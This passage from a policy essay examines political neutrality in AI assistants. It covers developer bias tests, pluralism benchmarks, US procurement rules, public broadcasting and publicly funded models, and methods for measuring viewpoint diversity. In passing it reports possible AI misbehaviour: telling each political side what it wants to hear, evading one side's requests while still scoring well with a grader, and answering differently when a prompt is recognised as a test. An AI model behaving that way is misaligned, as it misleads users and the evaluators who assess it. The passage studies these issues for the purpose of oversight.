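The first reply is neutral but leaves out every argument. Under the third standard, most voters would receive a one-sided reply, although the replies as a whole would match public opinion. The assistant could instead divide the space within each answer in the same proportions, but then abolition would get one sentence in fifty. Under Overton pluralism, the answer either explains abolition properly or omits it, depending on how much support a view needs to count as reasonable. Somebody has to set that threshold, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest using polls or some other top-down filter.

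The standards also conflict when the evidence favours one side. Suppose research has established that caps reduce the number of flats to rent. Due impartiality would let the assistant say so plainly. But if one user asks for evidence that caps reduce supply and another asks for evidence that they increase it, the assistant cannot give both equally strong evidence without misleading one of them. Overton pluralism has a similar risk, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, because too wide a window creates false balance. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that the models of the time did this badly. Their suggestion would bring the standard close to due impartiality.

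### How developers test their own models

Developers have mostly tested whether their models treat political requests consistently. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposite sides, for example by asking for arguments for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes and analysis. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers on whether both are equally helpful and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused.

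On the first measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treated the top four as similar. It ran Gemini and GPT-5 without system prompts and the others with them, and warns that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

A model can score high even if a typical user doesn't see both sides, because the test compares two answers and an ordinary user receives only one. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model in the test, but did so in only 46% of its responses, partly because many prompts asked for one-sided writing.

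Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on the test without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The score improved because the model treated the two sides more equally when users asked for funny political stories or persuasive arguments. With scores this high, the test has little room left to show further progress.

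OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach and looks for bias in individual answers. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that range from an emotional liberal wording, through a neutral one, to an emotional conservative wording. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
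- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing without a good reason

Political bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias. Emotional questions produced more, especially those with strongly liberal wording. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If only 1% of responses were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

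OpenAI left web search out of its test, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT's choice of newspapers biases its answers. Both tests also judge a model by its developer's own definition of a good answer, usually with a grader from the same company. Anthropic did check its results with other graders, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Under that standard, an assistant could score well by politely avoiding one side's requests.

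### Whether answers cover the main views

Neither company's test starts with a list of the views that people hold. A pair of prompts for and against rent caps would not reveal that an assistant never mentions limits on rent increases during a tenancy. OpenAI's grader could lower an answer's score for that omission, but only if it detected it.

Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who work outside the large developers, tried to measure coverage directly in "Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs" (2025). They asked 1,209 people from across the United States to judge how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views, and calculated the share of distinct viewpoints that each answer covered. Average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean full coverage. These scores are not comparable with Anthropic's percentages, but they suggest that treating two sides equally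 is not enough to represent the public.

This test, OvertonBench, can find a view only if someone in the sample holds it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses this limit and argues that a benchmark should record which people judged each view reasonable. A list of views from American participants might omit positions on rent that are common in Vienna or Berlin.

An assistant's score also depends on the software used to measure it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used different language models to check which views an answer contained. The same system scored 31.4 with one checking model and 60.3 with another, though the study's new training method scored higher than its rivals with both. Such tests are therefore better for ranking assistants than for setting a legal pass mark.

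An assistant can also cover a view but express it less often than people do. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared book reviews by people with reviews by five language models. They grouped sentences from 1,000 human reviews of each book into recurring points, then checked whether the models made the same points and how often. Some models, with suitable prompts, came close to covering the full range, but they all made the rarer points less often than people did. Book reviews are not political arguments, and most of the models were small, but the result suggests that a regulator could find nearly every view in a large sample of answers while most users never saw the less common ones.

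### Neutrality in US government contracts

The US government has gone furthest in formally requiring neutrality, although only for the AI it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing such judgments, according to the order's text in the Federal Register.

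The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to request a model's usage policy and technical summary, and to require a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests. OMB gives the example of paired prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier, but sets no pass mark. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the document reads more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than like the order's title.

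The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard contract clause. In March 2026 it proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. The June draft instead required them to "ensure" compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies objected.

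GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and instead asks for "reasonable efforts" to make answers factual and objective, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government may run its own automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon has kept closer to the order. On 20 October its head of contracting policy sent out templates for enforcing both principles and called compliance mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

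One argument for the order is that the government has a right to decide what it buys. An official who uses an assistant to summarise housing research should not get a summary shaped by the developer's hidden political preferences, whichever party those preferences favour. The order also cites real failures, such as an image generator changing the race of historical figures. It allows ideological judgments that users can see, and it does not directly regulate the assistants that companies offer to the public.

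Critics object that the state becomes the judge of neutrality. The order illustrates the problem, because its one example of an "ideological dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion, which mainly the president's political opponents support. A later president could name a different dogma. The fairness doctrine raised a similar problem. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in 1976 that Democratic officials had organised complaints under it in the 1960s to make right-wing radio programmes more expensive to broadcast.

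How far this objection goes depends on how the government enforces the rules. OMB's guidance mostly requires disclosure, which leaves developers free to choose a political approach and explain it. GSA's right to test for an undefined kind of content is more troubling, because the safest response for a company is to avoid whatever it guesses current officials would dislike. If the company retrains its model to please them, the public gets the changed version too, whereas a special system prompt for government customers would affect only those customers. The Constitution also limits what the government can require. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt its views as a condition of funding, because that would control what they said outside the funded programme.

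The European Union has no equivalent requirement. Kuenzler and Schmid, in *Shaping Minds with Machines*, write that neither of the EU's main laws on AI and online platforms deals directly with the selective presentation of views. They recommend shared benchmarks and outside audits in addition to competition.

### A view that every assistant leaves out

Even if a regulator were perfectly fair, requiring every assistant to be balanced in the same way might lead them all to leave out the same view, and no rival would correct the omission.

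In 2013 Stuart Prebble reviewed the range of opinion on the BBC for its governing body and found that the BBC had been slow to reflect the extent of public concern about immigration. He also thought that politicians had too much influence over which issues it debated. A broadcaster can balance the main parties carefully and still miss a concern that those parties prefer not to discuss. Newspapers such as the *Daily Mail*, which have no duty of impartiality, had compensated for the BBC's slowness by covering immigration heavily for years.

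The benefit of having several assistants depends largely on whether they omit the same ideas. Suppose each of four assistants leaves limits on rent increases during a tenancy out of one answer in five, independently of the others. A voter who asked all four would miss the idea about once in 600 times (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). If all four worked from the same official list of reasonable views and the idea wasn't on it, asking all four would not help. Most people ask only one assistant, so they would benefit from the differences mainly when journalists or rival companies noticed an omission and publicised it.

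A common test of equal treatment is less dangerous than a common list because it leaves more room for variety. For example, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same even-handedness score, but Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet in 35%. Anthropic argues that the industry would benefit from a shared standard for measuring political bias. Such a standard would make results easier to compare, but if every developer trained its models to pass the same pairs of prompts, views missing from those prompts could disappear from all the assistants at once. That risk would be smaller if several independent groups wrote the prompts and changed them regularly.

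## Public broadcasting and publicly funded assistants

Ownership limits, carriage duties and balance duties constrain existing companies, whereas public broadcasting adds a publicly funded supplier. For assistants, the same idea could mean supplying a public broadcaster's news to products such as ChatGPT, giving the broadcaster its own assistant, or funding a language model that anyone can use.

### What public broadcasting depends on

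A public broadcaster has a remit, a statement of what it must do in return for public funding. The remit usually includes impartial news and programmes that don't pay for themselves, such as reports on a regional parliament. Everyone must also be able to receive the service, because if the programmes required a subscription, they would mostly reach people who already follow politics.

A public broadcaster's funding and governance determine whether it can carry out its remit when ministers dislike the results. In Germany, an independent commission calculates how much money public broadcasters need, and the sixteen state parliaments approve the monthly fee that households pay. When Saxony-Anhalt blocked a rise of 86 cents in 2020, the Constitutional Court imposed it the following year. In 2014, the court had limited politicians and officials to a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies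 of ZDF, a national public broadcaster, after politicians on one of its boards refused to extend the editor-in-chief's contract. American public broadcasters had weaker protection. Congress used to approve their money two years ahead to keep it out of annual budget fights, but in July 2025 it cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved.

Supporters add that good public news raises rivals' standards, because viewers can switch to it for free. IPI, a press freedom organisation, says that public media drive competition and innovation, but offers no evidence. Newspaper publishers fear that free public news online will take their readers. "Crowding Out" (2020), by Annika Sehl, Richard Fletcher and Robert Picard, found little sign that commercial media do worse in European countries with stronger public broadcasters. But richer countries may be able to afford both kinds of media, so the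 comparison doesn't prove that public news helps its rivals.

Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act turned the main safeguards into EU law. According to RSF (2025), the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, it has bound member states since 8 August 2025. It has four parts:

- Public service media must be editorially and functionally independent, and must impartially provide a plurality of information and opinions.
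- Governments must appoint their managers through open procedures and can dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, with reasons that a court can review.
- Funding must be adequate, sustainable and predictable, under criteria set in advance.
- An independent body, or a mechanism free from government influence, must monitor compliance.

CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism in Florence, calls these principles "rather generic". It interprets the funding rule as requiring funding that lets a broadcaster plan several years ahead. Article 5 protects only media providers with a public service remit, so it would probably cover an assistant that a public broadcaster ran as part of its news service, but not a university or research institute that built a language model. Article 5 would therefore not stop a government from replacing the institute's director after the model gave an unwelcome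 answer about rents.

### What public news does for knowledge and polarisation

People in countries with strong public broadcasting tend to know more about public affairs. In "Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy" (2009), James Curran and colleagues surveyed Britain, Denmark, Finland and the United States. About 60% of Americans could not identify the Kyoto accords as a climate treaty, compared with about 20% of Danes and Finns. But the countries also differ in their schools and in how much they depend on events abroad, so television may explain only part of the gap.

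"Auntie Knows Best?" (2013), by Stuart Soroka and colleagues, got closer to a causal answer by comparing viewers of public and commercial news who were similar in other measured respects. Overall, viewers of public news knew more about current affairs, but this was not true in every country. The broadcaster's legal independence and share of public funding seemed to matter. Matching viewers cannot remove differences the survey did not measure, such as curiosity.

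Better causal evidence comes from Italy, though it concerns commercial television. Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels reached some towns several years before others, partly because of where the transmitters stood. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found in "The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV" (2019) that towns with early access later gave more votes to Berlusconi's party. People who had watched the channels as children also did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults. The channels carried almost no news at first, so the results suggest that what people watch instead of public television matters, but they don't measure what people learn from public news.

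The evidence on polarisation is mostly correlational. Anne Schulz, David Levy and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found in "Old, Educated, and Politically Diverse" (2019) that public news in eight European countries reached people across the political spectrum. A shared source could help opponents argue from the same facts, but people with moderate views may also be more willing to watch it, and the study did not separate the two explanations. Public broadcasters were worse at reaching younger and less educated people, whom a new assistant would also need to reach.

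### Supplying public news to commercial assistants

The simplest option is for a broadcaster to give the companies behind existing AI assistants a searchable feed of its reporting, with dates, corrections, and labels for comedy and opinion. A contract would require the companies to attribute the reporting accurately and include working links. The public already pays for the journalism, and the AI companies could also pay a fee. Each company would still control its assistant's answers, although the broadcaster's editors would control the feed. This option could reach more people than either of the others, but the BBC would have to stop blocking some assistants from using its content.

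*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) shows what can go wrong when assistants answer questions about the news. It reports a test that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants in 14 languages. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, context, and editorialising (adding a judgement that the source had not made). For each criterion, a journalist could record no problem, some problem, a significant problem or "don't know".

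| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| **All four** | **45%** | **31%** |

Gemini's sourcing faults account for much of the 45% of answers with significant faults, and the average for the other three assistants is about 34%. Across all four, 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy and 14% with context. Counting minor faults, 81% of answers were flawed. Fault rates also varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant faults in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

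The broadcasters had an interest in the result because they compete with assistants for audiences, and the study recommends that policymakers consider the prominence of public broadcasters' content. EBU (2025) added in its press release that its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing media laws. Anyone can check whether a link supports a claim, so the sourcing figures are harder to dispute than the judgements about context. The journalists did not grade human-written news summaries in the same way, so the study gives no newsroom error rate to compare with the 45%.

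The 51% figure in the British green paper came from an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025. In the BBC's part of the new study, the share fell to 37%. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round appears to have followed. Developers have since replaced the models, so the 45% figure applies to the free products of mid-2025 and probably overstates the problem today.

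Supplying public broadcasters' material to assistants may not be enough to prevent errors. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as fact, altered the quotation, and linked to a video from the *Telegraph*. A feed that labelled the programme as satire could have prevented Gemini from treating the joke as fact, but only Google could have prevented the altered quotation and the incorrect link. If every assistant relied on the same public feed, their answers might become more accurate and more alike.

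### Broadcasters' own assistants

A broadcaster that runs its own assistant can control the answers as well as the material. Swedish Radio added a chatbot to its app in March 2025. According to EBU's *Ask away* (2025), the chatbot answers only from Swedish Radio's own journalism and uses Neo, a tool the broadcasters' alliance developed. JournalismAI's *Beyond blue links* reports that SwissInfo and Latvia's public broadcaster, LSM, have also put versions of Neo on their websites. The Flemish broadcaster VRT has tested formats in which its journalists answer users' questions about subjects such as the war in Ukraine, and is studying how AI could extend this.

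The broadcaster pays for such an assistant from its normal budget, and a shared tool spreads the development cost. Its existing editors can set the rules and correct mistakes. But if the broadcaster rents the underlying model, another company will have done the post-training that influences which argument comes first in an answer.

An assistant limited to a closed archive gives answers that are easier to check, but it cannot answer questions about subjects the newsroom never covered. Neo records those questions, which shows editors what subjects their audience wants covered. Noir, who works on the project, told JournalismAI that broadcasters could eventually share their archives. A Swede asking about Oktoberfest would then get articles from a German broadcaster. Sharing would help pluralism more than a single archive does, because the London voter could read how public newsrooms in Berlin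 and Vienna had reported on rent caps in those cities.

ChatEurope already combines several newsrooms. European media organisations launched it in 2025 to answer questions about European affairs, at first in seven languages. The Decoder reported that early on it answered a question about Russia and Ukraine with an outdated article on gas transit. DW Innovation's *ChatEurope* says the assistant under-delivered at first and has since become much better, though DW is one of the partners. The European Commission pays part of the cost, but the makers said in a statement carried by PR Newswire that they have complete editorial independence. Asking ChatEurope about the Commission's own failures would be a good test of that claim.

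Figures on how many people use these chatbots are scarce. An assistant inside a radio station's app will mainly reach people who already use the app, so it may change how they get the station's news more than how many sources they see. Expansion by public broadcasters also brings conflict with newspapers. While the EU was negotiating Article 5, the newspaper publishers' association ENPA objected in *Preserving the economic viability of commercial media* to draft wording on funding for "new content and media forms". It warned that public broadcasters could use the money to offer more and more free online services, and a chatbot that answers in text would be such a service.

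### Publicly funded models

Some governments and public institutions have gone further and paid for the model itself.

| Project | Public contribution | Stage by early December 2026 | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Money from the board of the federal technology institutes, and a public supercomputer | Version 1.5, released in July | Over 4 million downloads and at least 70 deployments |
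| GPT-NL, Netherlands | €13.5 million | Beta, with a public version expected around the end of the year | Trials by selected organisations |
| AI for All, South Korea | 512 Nvidia B200 processors, and part of the running costs from 2027 | Launch set for 15 December | Not yet launched |

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built the language model Apertus and first released it in September 2025. Its main funder is the ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the telecoms company Swisscom (2025) also contributes. The developers publish its weights, training code and data, so outsiders can inspect what went into it. About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English.

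The download figure is weak evidence of how many people read Apertus's answers. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, as saying that Apertus was designed to give others something to build on, not to rival ChatGPT. An engineer at Artificialy, which uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested version 1.5 for answering citizens' questions and found it better than the original but still behind commercial models in faithfulness, meaning how far the sources support every part of an answer. That weakness matters more for news than a poor score in mathematics would.

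Apertus can still reach the public through other people's products. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter. Current AI, a partnership that hopes to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years for public alternatives, used Apertus to build an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat in seven weeks. But EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* says that EPFL neither operates the chatbot nor manages its deployment. The Swiss institutes govern the model, but the builder of each product decides how it answers questions on topics such as rents.

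The Dutch project, GPT-NL, is intended for a much smaller audience. Three public-interest bodies are building it: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative for education and research. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) describes trials in drafting government letters, sorting forensic evidence and improving Gem, an assistant that nearly 30 municipalities use. Organisations can request the weights and pay towards running costs. IO+ explains that the developers did not design it for casual conversation, so few voters will ask it about politics directly.

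GPT-NL's more original contribution is its agreement with the press. Publishers of more than 30 Dutch news titles and the news agency ANP are supplying archives for training, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), and the publishers receive payment. The developers also added technical measures to stop users from extracting the articles. The agreement may improve the model's Dutch and support newsrooms, but it doesn't give readers the newsrooms' current reporting.

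South Korea is trying to offer free AI assistants to everyone at once. Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, reports that the science ministry chose three groups of companies from six applicants to provide them. The assistants are meant to work as general chatbots and also carry out tasks, such as those involving public services. The operators must use other developers' models as well as their own. Naver, which runs the country's largest mobile platform and has its own model, did not take part, reportedly because of that requirement and the tight timetable.

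The three operators share suppliers, so they offer less external pluralism than they appear to. SK Telecom and KT both plan to use Motif 3, while SK Telecom and Kakao both plan to use K-EXAONE 2.0. The government's stated aims also differ from a public broadcaster's. President Lee Jae Myung emphasised national security and control of Korean data, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News as *South Korea to introduce public AI service on December 15, minister says* (2026). A service can meet both aims without giving anyone a wider range of political views.

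### Whether anyone would use them

If a public assistant answers 2% of a country's political questions, the other 98% of answers don't change. Nearly 23 million of South Korea's 51 million people used ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026). The country's science minister expects its planned free public assistant to be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid products. Being free is a limited advantage because ChatGPT also has a free version.

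Many European public broadcasters began as monopolies, so they did not have to compete for an audience at the start. A public assistant has to find another way to reach users. Kakao plans to put its service in its messaging app, and the BBC could offer an assistant to its existing audience, which includes most British adults. Without that kind of access to users, a public model is more useful as a component for newsrooms and small developers than as a source of exposure diversity. It would also put little pressure on commercial rivals to raise their standards, since they have no reason to respond to an assistant their users never try.

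More money would help, as the projects so far are small by broadcasting standards. The Dutch budget of €13.5 million comes to about 75 cents per resident in total, while Germany's Constitutional Court approved a broadcasting fee of €18.36 per household per month. Computer Weekly notes that competing with the leading models would take much more than the Dutch budget. The current low uptake therefore doesn't show that a well-funded public assistant would fail, but it gives governments little reason to expect large audiences soon.

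### Whether the state would control the answers

State funding can also turn a public service into a government's voice. After a new governing majority in Poland gave a minister power over appointments at the broadcaster TVP around the start of 2016, its news came to favour the governing party. Election observers from the OSCE, a European security organisation, concluded that TVP had served as a campaign tool for the president in 2020. The change can be less complete, as in Italy. "Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses" (2012), by Ruben Durante and Brian Knight, found that public television news there moved to the right when Berlusconi's coalition took office in 2001. Some left-leaning viewers switched to another public channel with a different line, which partly offset the effect.

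The German and Polish broadcasters both depended on public money, but German courts limited politicians' control of appointments and Polish law extended it. The comparison supports safeguards like those in Article 5 more than it supports avoiding public funding. A captured public assistant would also do less harm as one of several than as the default on every phone, because people would have alternatives. In Russia's 1999 election, the one national television channel independent of the government reached only part of the country. "Media and Political Persuasion" (Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2011) estimates that access to it cut the pro-government party's vote by about nine percentage points.

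Capture would be harder to notice in an assistant than on television. Italian viewers could compare two bulletins on the same evening, but an assistant answers each user privately. *Chatbots as a Source of Information*, by Luxembourg's media regulator ALIA, argues that developers exercise a form of editorial control over answers. A public developer would have the same control, and some existing models already follow their state's official positions. Publishing the training data, as Apertus's developers do, lets researchers inspect the model but not the instructions that another operator adds. A public operator would also need to publish its system prompt, record every change and let outsiders test the answers.

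Singapore avoids some of this ambiguity with a chatbot for official information, because users know they are asking the government. The government began testing it in August 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). South Korea's service will combine a general chatbot with help on taxes and certificates, so the same product may answer questions about the government's record. The conditions that Nam describes cover models and services, but none makes an independent body responsible for political answers. The ministry could still create such a body before people get used to asking the service about elections.

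## How to measure viewpoint diversity across models

South Korea's three free assistants will share some of their models, so having three operators may not produce three different outlooks. Measuring viewpoint diversity requires asking every assistant the same political questions many times, recording which viewpoints appear in the answers, and calculating how varied they are. A poor choice at any of these stages can make the assistants look more or less alike than they are. A register of owners or a count of cited newspapers cannot show whether their outlooks differ.

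### Choosing issues and writing prompts

A test measures diversity only on the issues it includes, so its designers should choose those issues before seeing any answers. "Artificial Hivemind" (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, argued that language models converge on similar answers, and its leading example was that their metaphors for time formed two groups. "How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?" (2026), by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, tested twelve topics fixed in advance. Time was the least diverse of the twelve by the original paper's measure of how similar one model's answers are to each other.

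One way to choose issues is from what people already ask. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) took 1.77 million opening prompts from real conversations and grouped the political ones by subject to arrive at 212 issues. But old conversations miss new controversies. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found only four prompts in this material about the conflict between Iran and the US and Israel. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) instead used 48 questions from Swiss referendums. A British regulator could combine users' questions, bills before Parliament and concerns that the main parties avoid. Ready-made questionnaires are less suitable. The Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis, suits Western politics best and covers few current issues, as *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) acknowledges.

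The wording of a prompt can bias a model's answers, and evaluators can mistake this for the model's own bias. IssueBench inserts each issue into templates taken from real requests, such as "write a blog about". Chalkidis compared templates of this kind with prompts that a language model had written from real examples. The neutral template on climate change asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed. On a scale from −2 (climate action is urgent) to +2 (it is not), GPT 5.4 mini's answers to requests for information averaged −1.63 with the templates and −0.39 with the generated prompts. Across all the neutral prompts, answers were on average 0.48 points from the midpoint with the templates and 0.07 with the generated prompts.

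Language models identified the templates as artificial more readily than people did. A model that recognises a prompt as a test may answer it differently from a user's question, though Chalkidis did not check this. Prompts generated by a model may also reflect that model's slant. A test therefore needs many wordings from more than one source, and its results should show how much the answers change between them.

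### Survey questions and open answers

Many tests give the model a survey question and a list of permitted answers. This takes little work and allows a direct comparison with people who answered the same survey. But *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose an option. The answers also depended on how the researchers forced the choice and phrased the question, and changed again when the models could write freely.

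Some of these effects have nothing to do with politics. Models may tend to agree with whatever statement they receive (acquiescence bias), which is one reason *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also collected open text. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of policy proposals. Reversing the order within pairs changed between 12% and 31% of the choices.

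A questionnaire may also fail to predict what a model would say about a concrete decision. Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with those of left-wing members of parliament. Nine leading models then voted on 48 referendum proposals, and their votes were centrist and varied with the language of the question. Two models voted No on 83–94% of the proposals, about as often on progressive proposals as on conservative ones. This looks like caution about change, which a left–right score would not show.

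Answers to open-ended questions should be the main evidence, because they are what users read. Survey questions are still useful for comparing models with public opinion, if the test varies their order and wording.

### Sampling each assistant repeatedly

An assistant can answer the same question differently each time. If it mentions limits on rent increases during a tenancy in 5% of its answers, a sample of ten answers will miss the idea about 60% of the time, and a sample of fifty will miss it about 8% of the time. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) asked 29 models for solutions to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each. A test needs enough repeats of each wording to show how much the answers vary by chance, and enough different wordings to show how much the phrasing matters.

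*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a thousand answers from one assistant show random variation in a single system, whereas answers to a poll of a thousand people differ because the people differ in their views.

Taking the same number of answers from each assistant does not make the comparison fair either, because a more varied assistant will have more rare ideas that the sample has not reached. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, correct for this by estimating coverage, the probability that the next claim will be one the sample already contains:

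coverage = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂]

Here *n* is the number of claims, *f*₁ the number of distinct claims that appear once, and *f*₂ the number that appear twice. With 100 claims, of which ten appear once and five appear twice, coverage is about 90%. The researchers then cut every model's sample down to the lowest coverage that any model reached.

The calculation also has to measure diversity on each question separately before averaging, as *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) does for reasoning problems. Otherwise an assistant with one fixed opinion on rents and another on nuclear power would look diverse only because the test asked about both.

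### Coding the viewpoints

A person or a program then has to sort thousands of answers into categories. IssueBench places each answer on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative, with a separate category for refusals. Two of its authors labelled 500 answers and disagreed on only 14. They then tested how well 13 language models could do the labelling. The best model scored 0.77 against the human labels, where 1 is perfect, and 0.88 when "entirely" and "mostly" counted as the same stance. It almost never mistook a supporting argument for an opposing one. But a scale from positive to negative cannot represent a third option. For example, an answer that favours limiting rent increases during a tenancy might be labelled neutral on rent caps.

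In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) avoids the scale by having a language model extract from an answer every statement that other people could agree or disagree with, leaving out facts, practical advice and hedging. Human checkers accepted 98.2% of 398 sampled extracts. Software then groups similar opinions. This step is less certain because somebody has to decide how similar two opinions must be to count as one.

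A language model used to label text may have political leanings. Chalkidis took a majority vote of three labelling models, one each from China, the European Union and the United States, and none from a company whose model was under test. The three agreed closely overall but least on Russia's war in Ukraine, and the Chinese model, DeepSeek, differed most from the other two. Close agreement may only mean that the labelling models make the same errors. Schaeffer and colleagues add that models used as judges prefer text that resembles their own, and that their ratings change with the instructions. People with different politics should therefore check a sample of the labels on every issue.

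Another approach uses embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compared stance scores from embeddings with people's ratings of 100 messages about climate change. The two correlated only moderately, and the scores were less reliable for messages that doubted human responsibility. Scores that are less accurate for dissenting views are a poor way to measure pluralism, at least without human checks.

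Refusals need their own scoring rule. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) explains that a forced-choice survey hides them, because the model has to pick an option and the researcher records it as a preference. Averages can also hide refusals. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) describes three assistants that could all average 5 on a ten-point abortion scale. One refuses every question and is assigned the midpoint by convention, another always gives a balanced answer, and the third tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear. Timoneda therefore records separately whether an assistant takes a position and what the position is. Timoneda counts an answer that sets out both sides without choosing as a refusal, but a measure of pluralism should not, because the user has read two viewpoints.

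### Turning viewpoints into a number

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) separates diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the answers divide among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Half of the measures used in the field did not fit this scheme, so "diversity" may mean quite different things in different papers.

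Shannon entropy combines variety and balance. If *p*ᵢ is the share of viewpoint *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

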